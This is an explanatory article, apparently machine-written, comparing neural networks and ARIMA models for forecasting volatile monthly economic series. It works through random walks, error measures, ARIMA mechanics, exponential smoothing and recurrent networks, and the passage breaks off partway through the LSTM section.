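# Neural Networks and ARIMA Models for Forecasting Volatile Monthly Economic Series

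## Volatile monthly series and how forecast error is measured

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a stock index at the end of each month or the monthly unemployment rate. Forecasting a series means estimating its next values from the values so far. The standard statistical tool is the ARIMA model (autoregressive integrated moving average), which forecasts with a weighted sum of past changes in the series and past forecast errors. The main alternative is a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that are tuned to fit known examples. A network can also represent nonlinear relationships, such as thresholds and saturation, which ARIMA's fixed weighted sum cannot.

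Researchers first applied a neural network to forecasting in 1964, according to *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018), but little followed until the training technique backpropagation arrived almost 20 years later. Hundreds of papers have since proposed networks and related methods as improvements on the older models. Whether these methods forecast monthly economic data more accurately depends partly on how much room for improvement those data leave.

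### What 30 years of months contain

Thirty years of monthly data contain 360 observations, and many series are much shorter. Makridakis and colleagues used 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition, a large forecasting contest whose results appeared in 2000. Each series had 81 to 126 months, and the researchers kept the last 18 for testing, which left 63 to 108 for training.

A model that forecasts from the latest 12 months gets its training examples by sliding a window along the series, with 12 months as inputs and the next month as the target. A 360-month series gives 348 examples, and a 63-month series gives 51. Some patterns recur far less often. The 30 years up to 2025 include 30 Decembers and three US recessions.

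Part of the movement in these numbers is trend, the slow rise or fall of the level, and part is seasonality, a pattern that repeats every 12 months. Statistical offices also revise their first estimates of macroeconomic series, such as industrial production, as more data come in. A forecaster working in March had only the first estimate for February, whereas a researcher who downloads the file years later trains a model on revised figures that nobody had at the time. Exchange rates and stock prices are not revised in this way.

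### Random walks and naive forecasts

Most statistical methods need a series that is stationary or that a simple transformation can make stationary. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) uses the strong definition, under which the joint distribution of a stretch of consecutive values is the same wherever in time the stretch begins. A stock index that has climbed from 500 to 2,000 does not meet this definition, since its average depends on the decade. The usual remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the month before, $y_t - y_{t-1}$. For prices, forecasters often take logarithms first, so that the change is roughly a percentage. Subtracting the value from the same month of the previous year, $y_t - y_{t-12}$, removes a stable seasonal pattern.

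Sometimes nothing predictable remains after differencing. The series is then a random walk:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \epsilon_{t+1}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a step that the past gives no help in predicting. Nau, in *Notes on the random walk model*, uses a stricter version in which all the steps come independently from one distribution, and adds that the walk has "drift" if the average step is not zero. For forecasting the level, the strict version asks for more than is necessary. The steps can be larger in some years than in others, and as long as their direction is unpredictable the best forecast is still the last value.

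The naive forecast is $\hat y_{T+h} = y_T$, where $T$ is the last known month and $h$ is the horizon, the number of months ahead. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that no model can beat it on a driftless random walk except by luck. Its error still grows with the horizon, because an $h$-month change is the sum of $h$ unpredictable steps. If the steps are uncorrelated with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. For an index at 2,000 whose monthly changes have a standard deviation of 4%, or 80 points, the naive forecast typically misses by about 80 points at one month, 160 at four months and 277 at twelve.

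The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same month of last year, is the natural benchmark for a series with a strong seasonal pattern. According to the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, it is the best possible forecast when each value equals the one a year earlier plus random noise. A third simple rule, which lecture slides from the University of New Mexico call the drift method, starts from the last value and adds the average past monthly change for each month ahead: $\hat y_{T+h} = y_T + h\,(y_T - y_1)/(T-1)$.

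### What "high volatility" can mean

Volatility is the size of the unpredictable month-to-month movements in a series. A toy maker's sales that triple every December are not volatile for that reason, because the seasonal naive forecast captures the jump. Several kinds of movement remain after trend and seasonality are removed, and they differ greatly in how much of them a better method could predict.

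The simplest kind of volatility is large noise of constant size. How well such a series can be forecast depends on whether shocks stay in the level. In the index above they do, so an 80-point rise moves the starting point for all later months, and past changes don't help predict the next one. A product's monthly sales might instead vary independently around a fixed 2,000 boxes, with a standard deviation of 57. The month-to-month changes would also have a standard deviation of about 80, since each combines the noise of two months, and the chart can look as rough as the index's. But a high month tends to precede a fall, and forecasting 2,000 every time gives a typical error of 57, which is 29% less than the naive forecast's 80.

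In many financial series the size of the noise changes over time, and calm years alternate with turbulent ones. These changes are often predictable, and models such as GARCH predict them by making the variance of the next error depend on the size of recent errors. Knowing the variance helps very little in forecasting the level. If forecasters knew that next month's standard deviation would be 8% instead of 4%, they would widen the range around the forecast but barely change the forecast itself.

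Monthly series also contain outliers, caused by single events such as a strike or a tax change. Tsay (1988), in *Outliers, level shifts, and variance changes in time series*, wrote that all three are common in applied work and often ignored. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, classified outliers by their effect over time. An additive outlier affects only one month, while a level shift is permanent. A temporary change fades, with an effect of $\omega\delta^k$ after $k$ months, where $\omega$ is the initial size; Chen and Liu recommend $\delta = 0.7$. An innovational outlier is a shock that spreads through the series according to the model's dynamics.

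Suppose steady sales of 2,000 boxes jump to 2,200. The right forecast for next month is 2,000 if the jump is an additive outlier, 2,140 if it is a temporary change, and 2,200 if it is a level shift. Identifying the type correctly could therefore improve a single month's forecast by up to 200 boxes. Chen and Liu prove, however, that the type cannot be identified from the data when the event falls on the last observation, because the estimated effect is then the same under all four definitions. A forecaster needs outside information or experience from other series that went through similar events. Outliers also distort a model's estimated weights, and those close to the end of the sample can seriously damage forecasts, according to *Detecting Outliers* in the SAS documentation.

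Breaks in level are the hardest to forecast. No method that uses only a series' past can predict an abrupt break unlike any in that past, and Hewamalage and colleagues add that even careful testing on historical data will then grossly underestimate future errors. When a break occurs, the naive forecast makes one large error and recovers the next month, while a model that pulls its forecasts toward the old average keeps missing. If the break reflects a change in the process that generates the data, the months before it are poor training data, and the usable history is shorter than 360 months.

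### RMSE, sMAPE and MASE

Three measures dominate the comparisons between networks and ARIMA. Write $y_t$ for the outcome, $\hat y_t$ for the forecast and $k$ for the number of test months. The root mean squared error is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}(y_t - \hat y_t)^2}$$

and it is in the units of the series. Squaring makes large misses expensive. A model that misses by 50 points in each of four months has an RMSE of 50. One that is exactly right three times and then misses by 150 has an RMSE of 75, although its average absolute error is lower, at 37.5. In a series with changing variance a few months can therefore decide the result. If ten months of a year have a standard deviation of 40 points and two have 160, those two account for about three quarters of the expected squared error.

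The mean of the possible outcomes is the forecast that minimizes RMSE, while the median does better on measures based on absolute errors. The gap between the mean and the median is small for the index, under 2 points if the log changes follow a bell curve around zero. It can be wide for a product that sells nothing in most months and a great deal in a few.

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is suitable for comparing forecasts of a single series, but when averaged over many series it mostly reflects those with the largest values. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, tested error measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series and judged RMSE too unreliable for comparing accuracy across series.

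The symmetric mean absolute percentage error removes the units:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\frac{|y_t - \hat y_t|}{|y_t| + |\hat y_t|}$$

Despite its name, symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) is lopsided. If the outcome is 2,000, a forecast of 1,800 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 2,200 scores 9.5%, so the measure favours models that forecast slightly high. It is also unreliable when values are near zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, tried a range of measures on three real series, one of them the monthly stock returns of the Walt Disney company, which include zeros and negative values. The percentage measures and those that divide by a benchmark's error month by month gave infinite or undefined results. When the series is the level of an index, sMAPE makes every model look accurate. If monthly changes have a standard deviation of 4%,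 the naive forecast scores about 3.2%, so a model with a reported error of 3.2% may be no better than the naive forecast.

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error as the replacement:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}|y_t - \hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

The numerator covers the test months. The denominator is the average error of a naive forecast over the $n$ training months, with $m = 1$ for the plain version and $m = 12$ for the seasonal version that Makridakis and colleagues used. MASE weights over-forecasts and under-forecasts equally and can be computed as long as the training series is not constant. A value below 1 means that the model's average error in the test months was smaller than the naive forecast's average error in training.

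A MASE below 1 means the model beat the naive forecast only when the horizons match and the test period is as calm as the training period. For a random walk, naive forecasts of each of the next 18 months have an average absolute error about 2.9 times the one-month error, so their MASE is about 2.9 with $m = 1$. With $m = 12$, the denominator is $\sqrt{12}$ times larger, and the same forecasts score about 0.85. A safer measure for a single series is the model's RMSE divided by that of the naive forecast over the same test months.

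### The ceiling on improvement

How far below 1 that ratio can fall has an exact answer at a horizon of one month. The naive forecast predicts no change, so its error is the change itself. If the changes average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, the naive RMSE is $\sigma$. Now let a model explain a share $R^2$ of that variance. What it leaves unexplained is $(1-R^2)\sigma^2$, and therefore

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{naive}}} = \sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

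For small $R^2$ the cut in error is about half of $R^2$. For the index at 2,000 with a naive RMSE of 80 points:

| Share of variance explained | RMSE in points | Cut in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.6 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 79.2 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 78.0 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 75.9 | 5.1% |
| 50% | 56.6 | 29% |
| 80% | 35.8 | 55% |

HWR Berlin's *R^2 Statistic* uses the case in the last row to argue that explained variance exaggerates how much uncertainty a model removes. A model that explains 2% of the variance in the index's changes reduces a typical error of 80 points by less than one point.

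All of this also holds for nonlinear models. The largest $R^2$ available to a model that uses only the past of a series is the variance of the best possible forecast of the next change, divided by $\sigma^2$. A network can come closer to that limit than ARIMA if the next change depends nonlinearly on the past.

If an index rises by an average of 10 points a month and its monthly changes have a standard deviation of 80 points, the naive RMSE is $\sqrt{80^2 + 10^2} = 80.6$. Adding the average change to the naive forecast cuts this error by 0.8%, which is most of the reduction a model with an $R^2$ of 2% achieves. A small improvement over the naive forecast may therefore come from the trend alone.

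The other correction is for estimation error. A linear regression with 12 lagged changes, fitted to about 348 examples of pure noise, will on average appear to explain about 3.5% of the variance in those examples. On new months, the errors in its 12 weights raise the squared error by nearly 4%. A regression with a true $R^2$ of 2% would therefore do about 1% worse than the naive forecast, which is why $R^2$ should be measured on months the model has not seen.

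That number can be small for stock returns. Goyal and Welch (2008), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested regressions that forecast the equity premium, the return on the stock market minus the short-term interest rate. The economists Campbell and Thompson summarize an earlier version as finding that the average past premium forecast better than the regressions did. They replied that many of the regressions beat the average once the forecaster imposes weak restrictions on the signs of the coefficients and of the forecasts, as one would expect if estimation error caused much of the regressions' poor performance. They describe the remaining explanatory power as small but large enough to matter to an investor who trades off return against risk.

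Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, retested 29 later predictors of the equity premium from 26 papers, using data to the end of 2021. More than a third were no longer statistically significant even in the data used to fit them, and half of the rest forecast poorly on new data.

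## How an ARIMA model produces a forecast

For a price or an index, an ARIMA model usually amounts to the naive forecast plus two corrections, one based on recent changes in the series and one on recent forecast errors. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularized these models with their 1970 textbook *Time Series Analysis*, which OTexts' *Further reading* still recommends. Their method has three stages, which O'Reilly's *Stochastic Model Building* lists as identification, estimation and diagnostic checking. The analyst picks a plausible form for the model, estimates its weights, and checks whether the errors still contain a pattern. If they do, the analyst tries another form.

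### The three parts of the model

The autoregressive part forecasts a series from its own last $p$ values:

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $c$ is a constant, the $\phi$s are weights, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the unpredictable error. With one lag and a weight between 0 and 1, the forecast moves back toward the long-run average. If monthly sales average 2,000 boxes, $\phi_1$ is 0.5 and last month's sales were 2,200, the next three forecasts are 2,100, 2,050 and 2,025. With $\phi_1 = 1$ and no constant, the model is a random walk.

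"Integrated" refers to differencing. The model forecasts the monthly changes, written $y'_t$, and adds them to the last known value. The number of rounds of differencing, $d$, is 0 for a series that returns to a fixed average and usually 1 for a price. OTexts' *ARIMA models* finds almost no practical use for more than 2 rounds. The choice of $d$ largely determines the long-range forecast. With $d = 0$, the forecasts settle at the average of the data and the intervals around them stop widening, while with $d = 1$ the intervals widen without limit. Differencing a series that does not need it creates patterns that were not in the data. For example, if sales vary independently around 2,000, their monthly changes tend to alternate between rises and falls.

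The moving-average part uses the last $q$ forecast errors. Nobody observes these directly, so the software works through the history month by month, forecasting each value and recording the miss. In a model with one difference and one error term, the next forecast is

$$\hat y_{T+1} = y_T + \theta_1 e_T$$

where $e_T$ is the latest miss. Suppose the forecast was 2,000 boxes, sales came in at 2,200, and $\theta_1$ is $-0.7$. The next forecast is $2{,}200 - 0.7 \times 200 = 2{,}060$, so the model keeps 30% of the surprise and discards the rest. It does this with every surprise of that size, whether the cause was a one-month promotion or a permanent new customer. One error term can also replace a long list of autoregressive ones, since each miss depends on all earlier values, with weights that shrink as the values get older.

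Together the parts make the ARIMA($p,d,q$) model:

$$y'_t = c + \phi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y'_{t-p} + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q} + \varepsilon_t$$

ARIMA(0,1,0) gives the naive forecast without a constant and the drift forecast with one. For given orders $p$, $d$ and $q$, software estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, finding the values that make the observed data most probable. These values are close to those that minimize the squared one-month forecast errors.

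### A forecast worked by hand

Take an ARIMA(1,1,0) model with no constant and $\phi_1 = 0.3$, for a price that was 100 two months ago and 110 last month. The last change was 10, so the model forecasts a further change of $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ and a price of 113. For the month after, the forecast change of 3 stands in for the unknown actual one. The next change is $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$, which gives 113.9. The additions shrink by 70% each month, and the forecasts level off at

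$$110 + 10 \times \frac{0.3}{1 - 0.3} \approx 114.3$$

The uncertainty grows in the opposite way. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 5. The first forecast then has an error standard deviation of 5. At two months, the first month's error counts 1.3 times, because it raises the price itself and also adds 0.3 of itself to the next change. The second month's error counts once:

$$\sqrt{(1.3 \times 5)^2 + 5^2} \approx 8.2$$

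Gu (2024), in *Forecasting*, derives the general formula used to calculate the remaining rows below. The last column is the RMSE of the naive forecast over many months of the same series.

| Months ahead | Forecast | Standard deviation of error | 95% interval | Naive RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113.0 | 5.0 | 103.2 to 122.8 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 113.9 | 8.2 | 97.8 to 130.0 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 114.2 | 10.7 | 93.1 to 135.2 | 11.0 |
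| 12 | 114.3 | 23.9 | 67.3 to 161.2 | 24.1 |

With a coefficient of 0.3, the model explains $0.3^2 = 9\%$ of the variance in next month's change, so its error one month ahead is 4.6% lower than the naive forecast's. The advantage shrinks to 3.0% at two months and 0.4% at twelve, so a comparison that averages errors over an 18-month horizon will hide most of it.

The 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. According to OTexts, ARIMA intervals tend to be too narrow because the calculation treats the estimated weights and chosen orders as exact and assumes that past patterns will continue.

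### Seasonal terms for monthly data

A seasonal ARIMA model adds the same three parts at a spacing of 12 months. Its orders go in a second bracket, as in ARIMA($p,d,q$)($P,D,Q$)$_{12}$. A common form for monthly data, which Gu (2024), in *Seasonal Models*, uses as an example, is ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)$_{12}$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + (y_{t-12} - y_{t-13}) + \varepsilon_t + \theta\varepsilon_{t-1} + \Theta\varepsilon_{t-12} + \theta\Theta\varepsilon_{t-13}$$

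Without the error terms, the forecast for December is this November's value plus last year's change from November to December. If a toy maker sold 1,900 boxes last November, 5,700 last December and 2,100 this November, the forecast is $2{,}100 + 3{,}800 = 5{,}900$. But if sales triple every December, the forecast should be 6,300. The model gives this result if the analyst takes logarithms first, because tripling then becomes adding a constant.

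The seasonal error weight $\Theta$ limits how much one unusual December affects the next December's forecast. If $\Theta$ is $-0.6$ and last December's sales beat the forecast by 1,000 boxes, the model removes 600 of those boxes from this December's forecast.

### Automatic selection of the orders

Choosing the orders by eye takes skill, and a firm may need monthly forecasts for more than a thousand product lines. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, described the procedure that studies comparing ARIMA with neural networks now usually use. The software first decides how many times to difference the series, then searches for the other orders.

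The procedure chooses $d$ with the KPSS test, a unit-root test of whether a series needs differencing. The test assumes that the series is stationary, and the software differences the series only if the data contradict this assumption. It then tests the differenced series again. Most other unit-root tests start from the opposite assumption and so lead to more differencing, which Hyndman and Khandakar avoid because unnecessary differences harm forecasts and widen prediction intervals. The 2008 version used a separate test for seasonal differences, but Hyndman's *auto.arima* documents a later switch to a measure of seasonal strength.

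For the remaining orders the software minimizes a score, the corrected Akaike information criterion:

$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2K + \frac{2K(K+1)}{n-K-1}$$

$L$ is the likelihood, $K$ is the number of estimated quantities, including the error variance, and $n$ is the number of observations after differencing. A better fit lowers the first term, while each extra weight raises the other two, by about 2 points in total when there are several hundred observations. The score cannot be used to choose $d$, because differencing changes the data on which the software computes the likelihood.

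Even with $p$ and $q$ no higher than 3 and $P$ and $Q$ no higher than 1, there are 480 candidate models, so the search is stepwise. It fits four simple models, keeps the one with the lowest score, and then tries its neighbours, for instance with $p$ or $q$ one higher or lower. It moves to a neighbour that scores lower and stops when none does. The search can miss the best model, though the loss in accuracy is often small. OTexts compared 16 seasonal ARIMA models on monthly sales of corticosteroid drugs in Australia, using 15 years of data for training and two for testing. The default search picked a model with an RMSE of 0.0630 million Australian dollars, against 0.0619 million for the best of the 16 and 0.0668 million for the worst.

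Choosing the orders is harder with a short series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, generated artificial series from known formulas. On 24-observation series from three non-seasonal ARIMA processes, automatic ARIMA's average error was 10% to 14% larger than that of a model that was given the true orders and estimated only the weights.

### What volatility does to the model

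Changing variance harms the forecast itself least. The weights describe how the expected next value depends on the past, and this relationship can stay the same while the errors grow and shrink. The estimated weights do become less precise, because volatile months dominate the squared errors used to estimate them.

The interval is affected more. An ARIMA model has one error variance for all months, although Hyndman and Khandakar note that this assumption is not always appropriate. In the earlier example of a year with ten months at a standard deviation of 40 points and two at 160, the pooled standard deviation is about 75, so the 95% interval is plus or minus 147 points in every month. Almost every outcome falls inside it in the calm months, but about 36% fall outside it in the turbulent months, instead of the intended 5%. Average coverage over the year is still 94%, so a check that pools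 all months would find little wrong. Taking logarithms helps if the noise grows with the level of the series. For calm and turbulent spells that come and go, the forecaster needs a model of the variance, such as GARCH.

*The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models* (Ledolter, 1989) showed that outliers carry over into the next forecasts and bias the estimated weights. If the 110 in the price model above was a one-month error in the data and the true price stayed at 100, the model forecasts 113 for the next month, when the price is actually 100. It then forecasts 97 for the month after, because it continues the apparent fall from 110 to 100. One month later the forecast is back at 100.

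An outlier affects the weights for as long as it stays in the training data. Suppose the analyst fits the same model to 348 monthly changes, and one month's price is wrong by 50 points, ten times the error standard deviation. The series of changes then contains a rise of 50 followed at once by a fall of 50. This pair alone lowers the least-squares estimate of the coefficient from 0.3 to about 0.02 and raises the estimated error standard deviation from 5 to about 6.5. The forecast becomes almost identical to the naive one and loses only about 5% in accuracy, but every interval is 29% too wide. This agrees with Ledolter's general finding that the loss of accuracy is rather small if the outlier is not too close to the end of the data, but that the width of the intervals is quite sensitive to outliers.

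A permanent break of the same size adds one large change that is not reversed. The estimated coefficient falls only to about 0.24 and the error standard deviation rises to 5.7, so a model with $d = 1$ still forecasts fairly well. With $d = 0$, the forecasts keep returning to an average of the old and new levels. *Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995) reports that untreated events of these two kinds make ARIMA forecasts considerably worse, by an amount that depends on the timing of the event and the type of ARIMA model. Such events can also make the forecast intervals much too wide. Ebrahim and El-Kotory included series with a jump of ten noise standard deviations in the training data, and the 80% intervals of every classical method they tested contained at least 96.6% of the outcomes.

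On a random walk the true weights are all zero, and the search includes ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant, which gives the naive forecast. A well-behaved selection procedure therefore ends up at or near that forecast. An unnecessary weight still improves the fit a little by chance. With 348 monthly changes, the improvement exceeds the AICc penalty of 2 points about 16% of the time, and more often when the search tries several terms. A weight selected this way is typically around 0.1, so after an 80-point change the forecast differs from the naive one by about 8 points. On average, such a weight raises the RMSE by about half a percent.

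Real series often give similar results. Hyndman and Khandakar's procedure chose ARIMA(0,1,1) for 125 months of US ten-year bond yields, with $\theta_1 = 0.32$. If last month's yield was 0.2 percentage points above the forecast, the model's forecast for every future month is 0.06 points above the latest yield.

### Limits of the method

An ARIMA forecast responds linearly to past data. In the price example, a rise of 10 points adds 3 to the next forecast, a rise of 20 adds 6, and a fall of 10 subtracts 3. Fixed weights cannot reproduce a commodity price that jumps only when stocks drop below some threshold. Makridakis and colleagues describe ARIMA as the linear form of the multilayer perceptron, the most popular type of neural network, and therefore consider it a good benchmark for machine learning methods.

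Each model is also fitted to only one series. A retailer with a thousand products fits a thousand separate models, and the model for a product launched last year can't use the records of similar products that went through the same seasons. This matters little when there are 360 months of data to estimate two or three weights, but many demand series are far shorter.

Two years of monthly data are too few for seasonal terms. A seasonal difference removes 12 of the 24 months and a first difference removes one more, leaving 11 values. No two of these are 12 months apart, so the data contain no direct evidence about a weight at lag 12. With 11 observations, a fourth estimated quantity also raises the AICc penalty by 5.2 points, compared with about 2 with a long series. Automatic ARIMA accordingly chose a non-seasonal model for every one of Ebrahim and El-Kotory's 24-month seasonal series. The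 seasonal naive forecast has no weights to estimate and needs only the last 12 months.

### The other classical methods in comparisons

Studies that test networks against ARIMA usually include several other statistical methods. The oldest family is exponential smoothing, which dates from the 1950s. Its simplest form keeps a running estimate of the level,

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

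and uses the latest estimate as the forecast for all future months. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a jump from a steady 2,000 to 2,200 gives a forecast of 2,060, the same as the ARIMA(0,1,1) model with $\theta_1 = -0.7$. The two models are equivalent whenever $\theta_1 = \alpha - 1$. Holt's method adds a trend, the damped version makes the trend fade as the horizon grows, and the Holt-Winters method adds a seasonal pattern.

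The family of exponential smoothing models is called ETS, for error, trend and seasonality, and has 30 members in Hyndman and Khandakar's classification. Software usually picks one by the AIC or the AICc. Every linear member is a special case of ARIMA, but ETS also includes nonlinear models with no ARIMA equivalent, such as those whose errors are a percentage of the level. In the M3 competition, ARIMA forecast the annual series better than ETS, but ETS did better on the seasonal series, even though there are more seasonal ARIMA models to choose from. Hyndman has suggested that a larger set of candidates may itself harm forecasts, because choosing among them adds uncertainty.

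The Theta method removes seasonality, fits a straight line through the whole series, and averages that line's forecast with an exponential smoothing forecast from a version of the series with exaggerated bends. The result is roughly a simple exponential smoothing forecast with half the line's slope added for each month ahead, or about 5 points a month if the line rises by 10. Theta was the most accurate method in M3. In results reproduced by Makridakis and colleagues, its average sMAPE over all 3,003 series and 18 horizons was 13.0%, compared with 13.6% for damped exponential smoothing, 14.0% for the Box-Jenkins ARIMA entry and 15.5% for Naive 2, a naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment. A network that is more accurate than ARIMA may therefore still be less accurate than Theta.

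The last common benchmark is a plain average of several forecasts. The Comb method averages simple, Holt and damped exponential smoothing, and Ebrahim and El-Kotory averaged Theta, ETS and ARIMA. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If one method forecasts 113, another 105, and the outcome is 108, they miss by 5 and 3, but their average of 109 misses by only 1. The absolute error of an average forecast is never larger than the average absolute error of the individual forecasts, though it can be larger than the error of the best one.

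## How a neural network produces a forecast from the same data

A neural network forecasts with weighted sums, as an autoregression does, but it applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum before combining the results. It can use the same 12 past changes, and it is usually trained to minimize the same squared error one month ahead. The nonlinear functions let it fit nonlinear relationships, but it has many more weights than the autoregression.

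### Feed-forward networks on past values

The simplest type, the feed-forward network or multilayer perceptron, has a layer of hidden units between the inputs and the forecast. With $p$ past values $x_1, \dots, x_p$ and $k$ hidden units,

$$h_j = g\Big(a_j + \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_{ji}x_i\Big), \qquad \hat y = b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j h_j$$

The $w$s and $v$s are weights, $a_j$ and $b$ are constants, and $g$ is the activation function, the curve that bends each sum.

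Without a nonlinear activation function, the network is an autoregression. Suppose the inputs are the last two monthly changes. One hidden unit computes $0.5x_1 + 0.2x_2$, another computes $0.1x_1 - 0.4x_2$, and the output layer adds 0.4 times the first to the second. The forecast is $0.3x_1 - 0.32x_2$. Two weights could produce the same forecast directly, and adding more linear layers would not change this. *AR-Net* (2019) drops the hidden layer and trains on squared error, which moves its weights toward the values a least-squares autoregression would give. *Fast and Interpretable Autoregressive Estimation with Neural Network Backpropagation* (2026) adds a transformation that turns the network's weights into autoregressive coefficients meeting the conditions for a stationary series.

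A feed-forward network has no counterpart to ARIMA's moving-average part, so it needs many past values as inputs instead. To match the ARIMA(0,1,1) model with $\theta_1 = -0.7$, its weights on past changes must be −0.7, −0.49, −0.34 and so on, and the twelfth weight is still −0.014.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps. For example, if a network has a single weight of 0.3 and the last change was 10, it forecasts a next change of 3. If the actual next change is 5, the squared error is 4. The slope of the squared error with respect to the weight is $-2 \times 10 \times (5-3) = -40$, so a larger weight would reduce the error. With a learning rate (step size) of 0.001, the weight rises to 0.34 and the forecast to 3.4. Backpropagation computes these slopes for every weight in every layer. One pass through the training data is called an epoch.

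### What a curved unit adds

The function tanh, a common activation function, is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. A network with one tanh unit might forecast the next change as $10\tanh(0.03x)$, where $x$ is the last change. For small changes, this rule is nearly the same as the linear rule $0.3x$.

| Last change | Linear forecast | Forecast with tanh |
|---|---|---|
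| 10 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 15.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 30.0 | 10.0 |

The tanh rule limits the damage if a change of 50 comes from a recording error. It is also the better rule if large moves in the series continue less than small ones. The data contain little evidence on whether they do, because only a handful of extreme months can show which rule is right. In the price model of the previous section, errors have a standard deviation of 5, so a change of 10 is already unusual, yet the two rules differ by less than 0.1 at that size.

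A constant inside a unit lets the network respond only to changes past a threshold. The rule $10 + 10\tanh(-0.5x - 10)$ forecasts a rebound of 20 after a fall of 30 and almost none after a fall of 10 or after any rise. With enough units, a network can approximate any continuous function, a 1989 result that *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* (2022) cites. The result guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training on about a hundred months of data may not find them.

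*Theoretical analysis of deep neural networks for temporally dependent observations* (2022) compared a network with 20 units in each hidden layer to linear regression on artificial series of 100 to 6,400 observations. On the two linear autoregressions, the regression converged quickly to the true relationship. On two nonlinear series, it converged slowly and the network did better. In one of the nonlinear series, each value was half the absolute value of the previous one, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of this series has an RMSE of 1 and the best linear rule has an RMSE of about 1.04, so a network can improve on the linear rule by at most about 4%, even though the relationship is entirely nonlinear.

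### Why price levels cause trouble

The output of a network with tanh units is bounded because each unit lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a price stays between 80 and 120 during training and follows a random walk, so the best forecast is the last price. The one-unit network $100 + 60\tanh((y-100)/60)$ is nearly right over this range, forecasting 119.3 at a price of 120. If the price later rises to 200, the network forecasts 156, and at 300 it forecasts just under 160, its upper limit. The naive forecast and an ARIMA model with one difference both start from the last price, however far it has moved.

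Scaling the training prices to lie between −1 and 1 does not solve the problem, since a price of 200 then becomes 5. Rectified linear units, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise, do not level off as the sum grows. But beyond the training range, the network's forecast follows a straight line whose slope depends on a few training months near the edge of that range.

Leisch, Trapletti and Hornik proved more generally, in *Stationarity and Stability of Autoregressive Neural Network Processes*, that a series generated by such a bounded network plus noise is always stationary in the long run. The network therefore cannot reproduce the growing variance of a random walk. It can imitate one over the training period, but its forecasts afterwards will be poor. They recommend differencing the data before training. The alternative is to add a shortcut connection, a linear path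 from the inputs straight to the output. With a shortcut weight of 1 on the last price, the curved part only has to forecast the change. Only the shortcut weights then determine whether the series is stationary, and if the curved part is zero, the model is an ordinary autoregression.

### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A feed-forward network treats its 12 inputs as 12 separate variables. A recurrent network reads the series month by month and carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each month to the next. Dey and Salem (2017), in *Gate-Variants of Gated Recurrent Unit (GRU) Neural Networks*, write the simple version as

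$$h_t = g(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b)$$

The network uses the same weights in every month. A linear recurrent unit can reproduce the moving-average part of an ARIMA model. If $h_t = x_t + 0.7h_{t-1}$, where $x_t$ is the latest change, then $h_t$ equals the latest forecast error of the ARIMA(0,1,1) model above, and that model's forecast of the next change is $-0.7h_t$.

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on patterns that span many months. To adjust a weight for its effect a year earlier, backpropagation multiplies the error signal once per month by the recurrent weight and the slope of the activation function. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, has a slope of at most 0.25. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) showed that with this function, the signal tends to vanish when the recurrent weights are below 4 in absolute size. With a weight of 1,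 at most one part in 17 million of the signal survives 12 months. The slope of tanh reaches 1, so the signal can fade more slowly.

Their remedy was the LSTM, a network with a separate memory, the cell state, that passes from month to month with a fixed weight of 1. An input gate controls what enters the memory and an output gate controls what leaves it. In this first version the memory could grow without limit on a continuous stream of data. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, therefore added a forget gate, and the standard LSTM now has all three. For one input and one unit, the equations are

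$$f_t = \sigma(w_f x_t + u_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(w_i x_t + u_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(w_o x_t + u_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(w_c x_t + u_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so that each gate lies between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The candidate $\tilde c_t$ is the new content that the input gate lets in.

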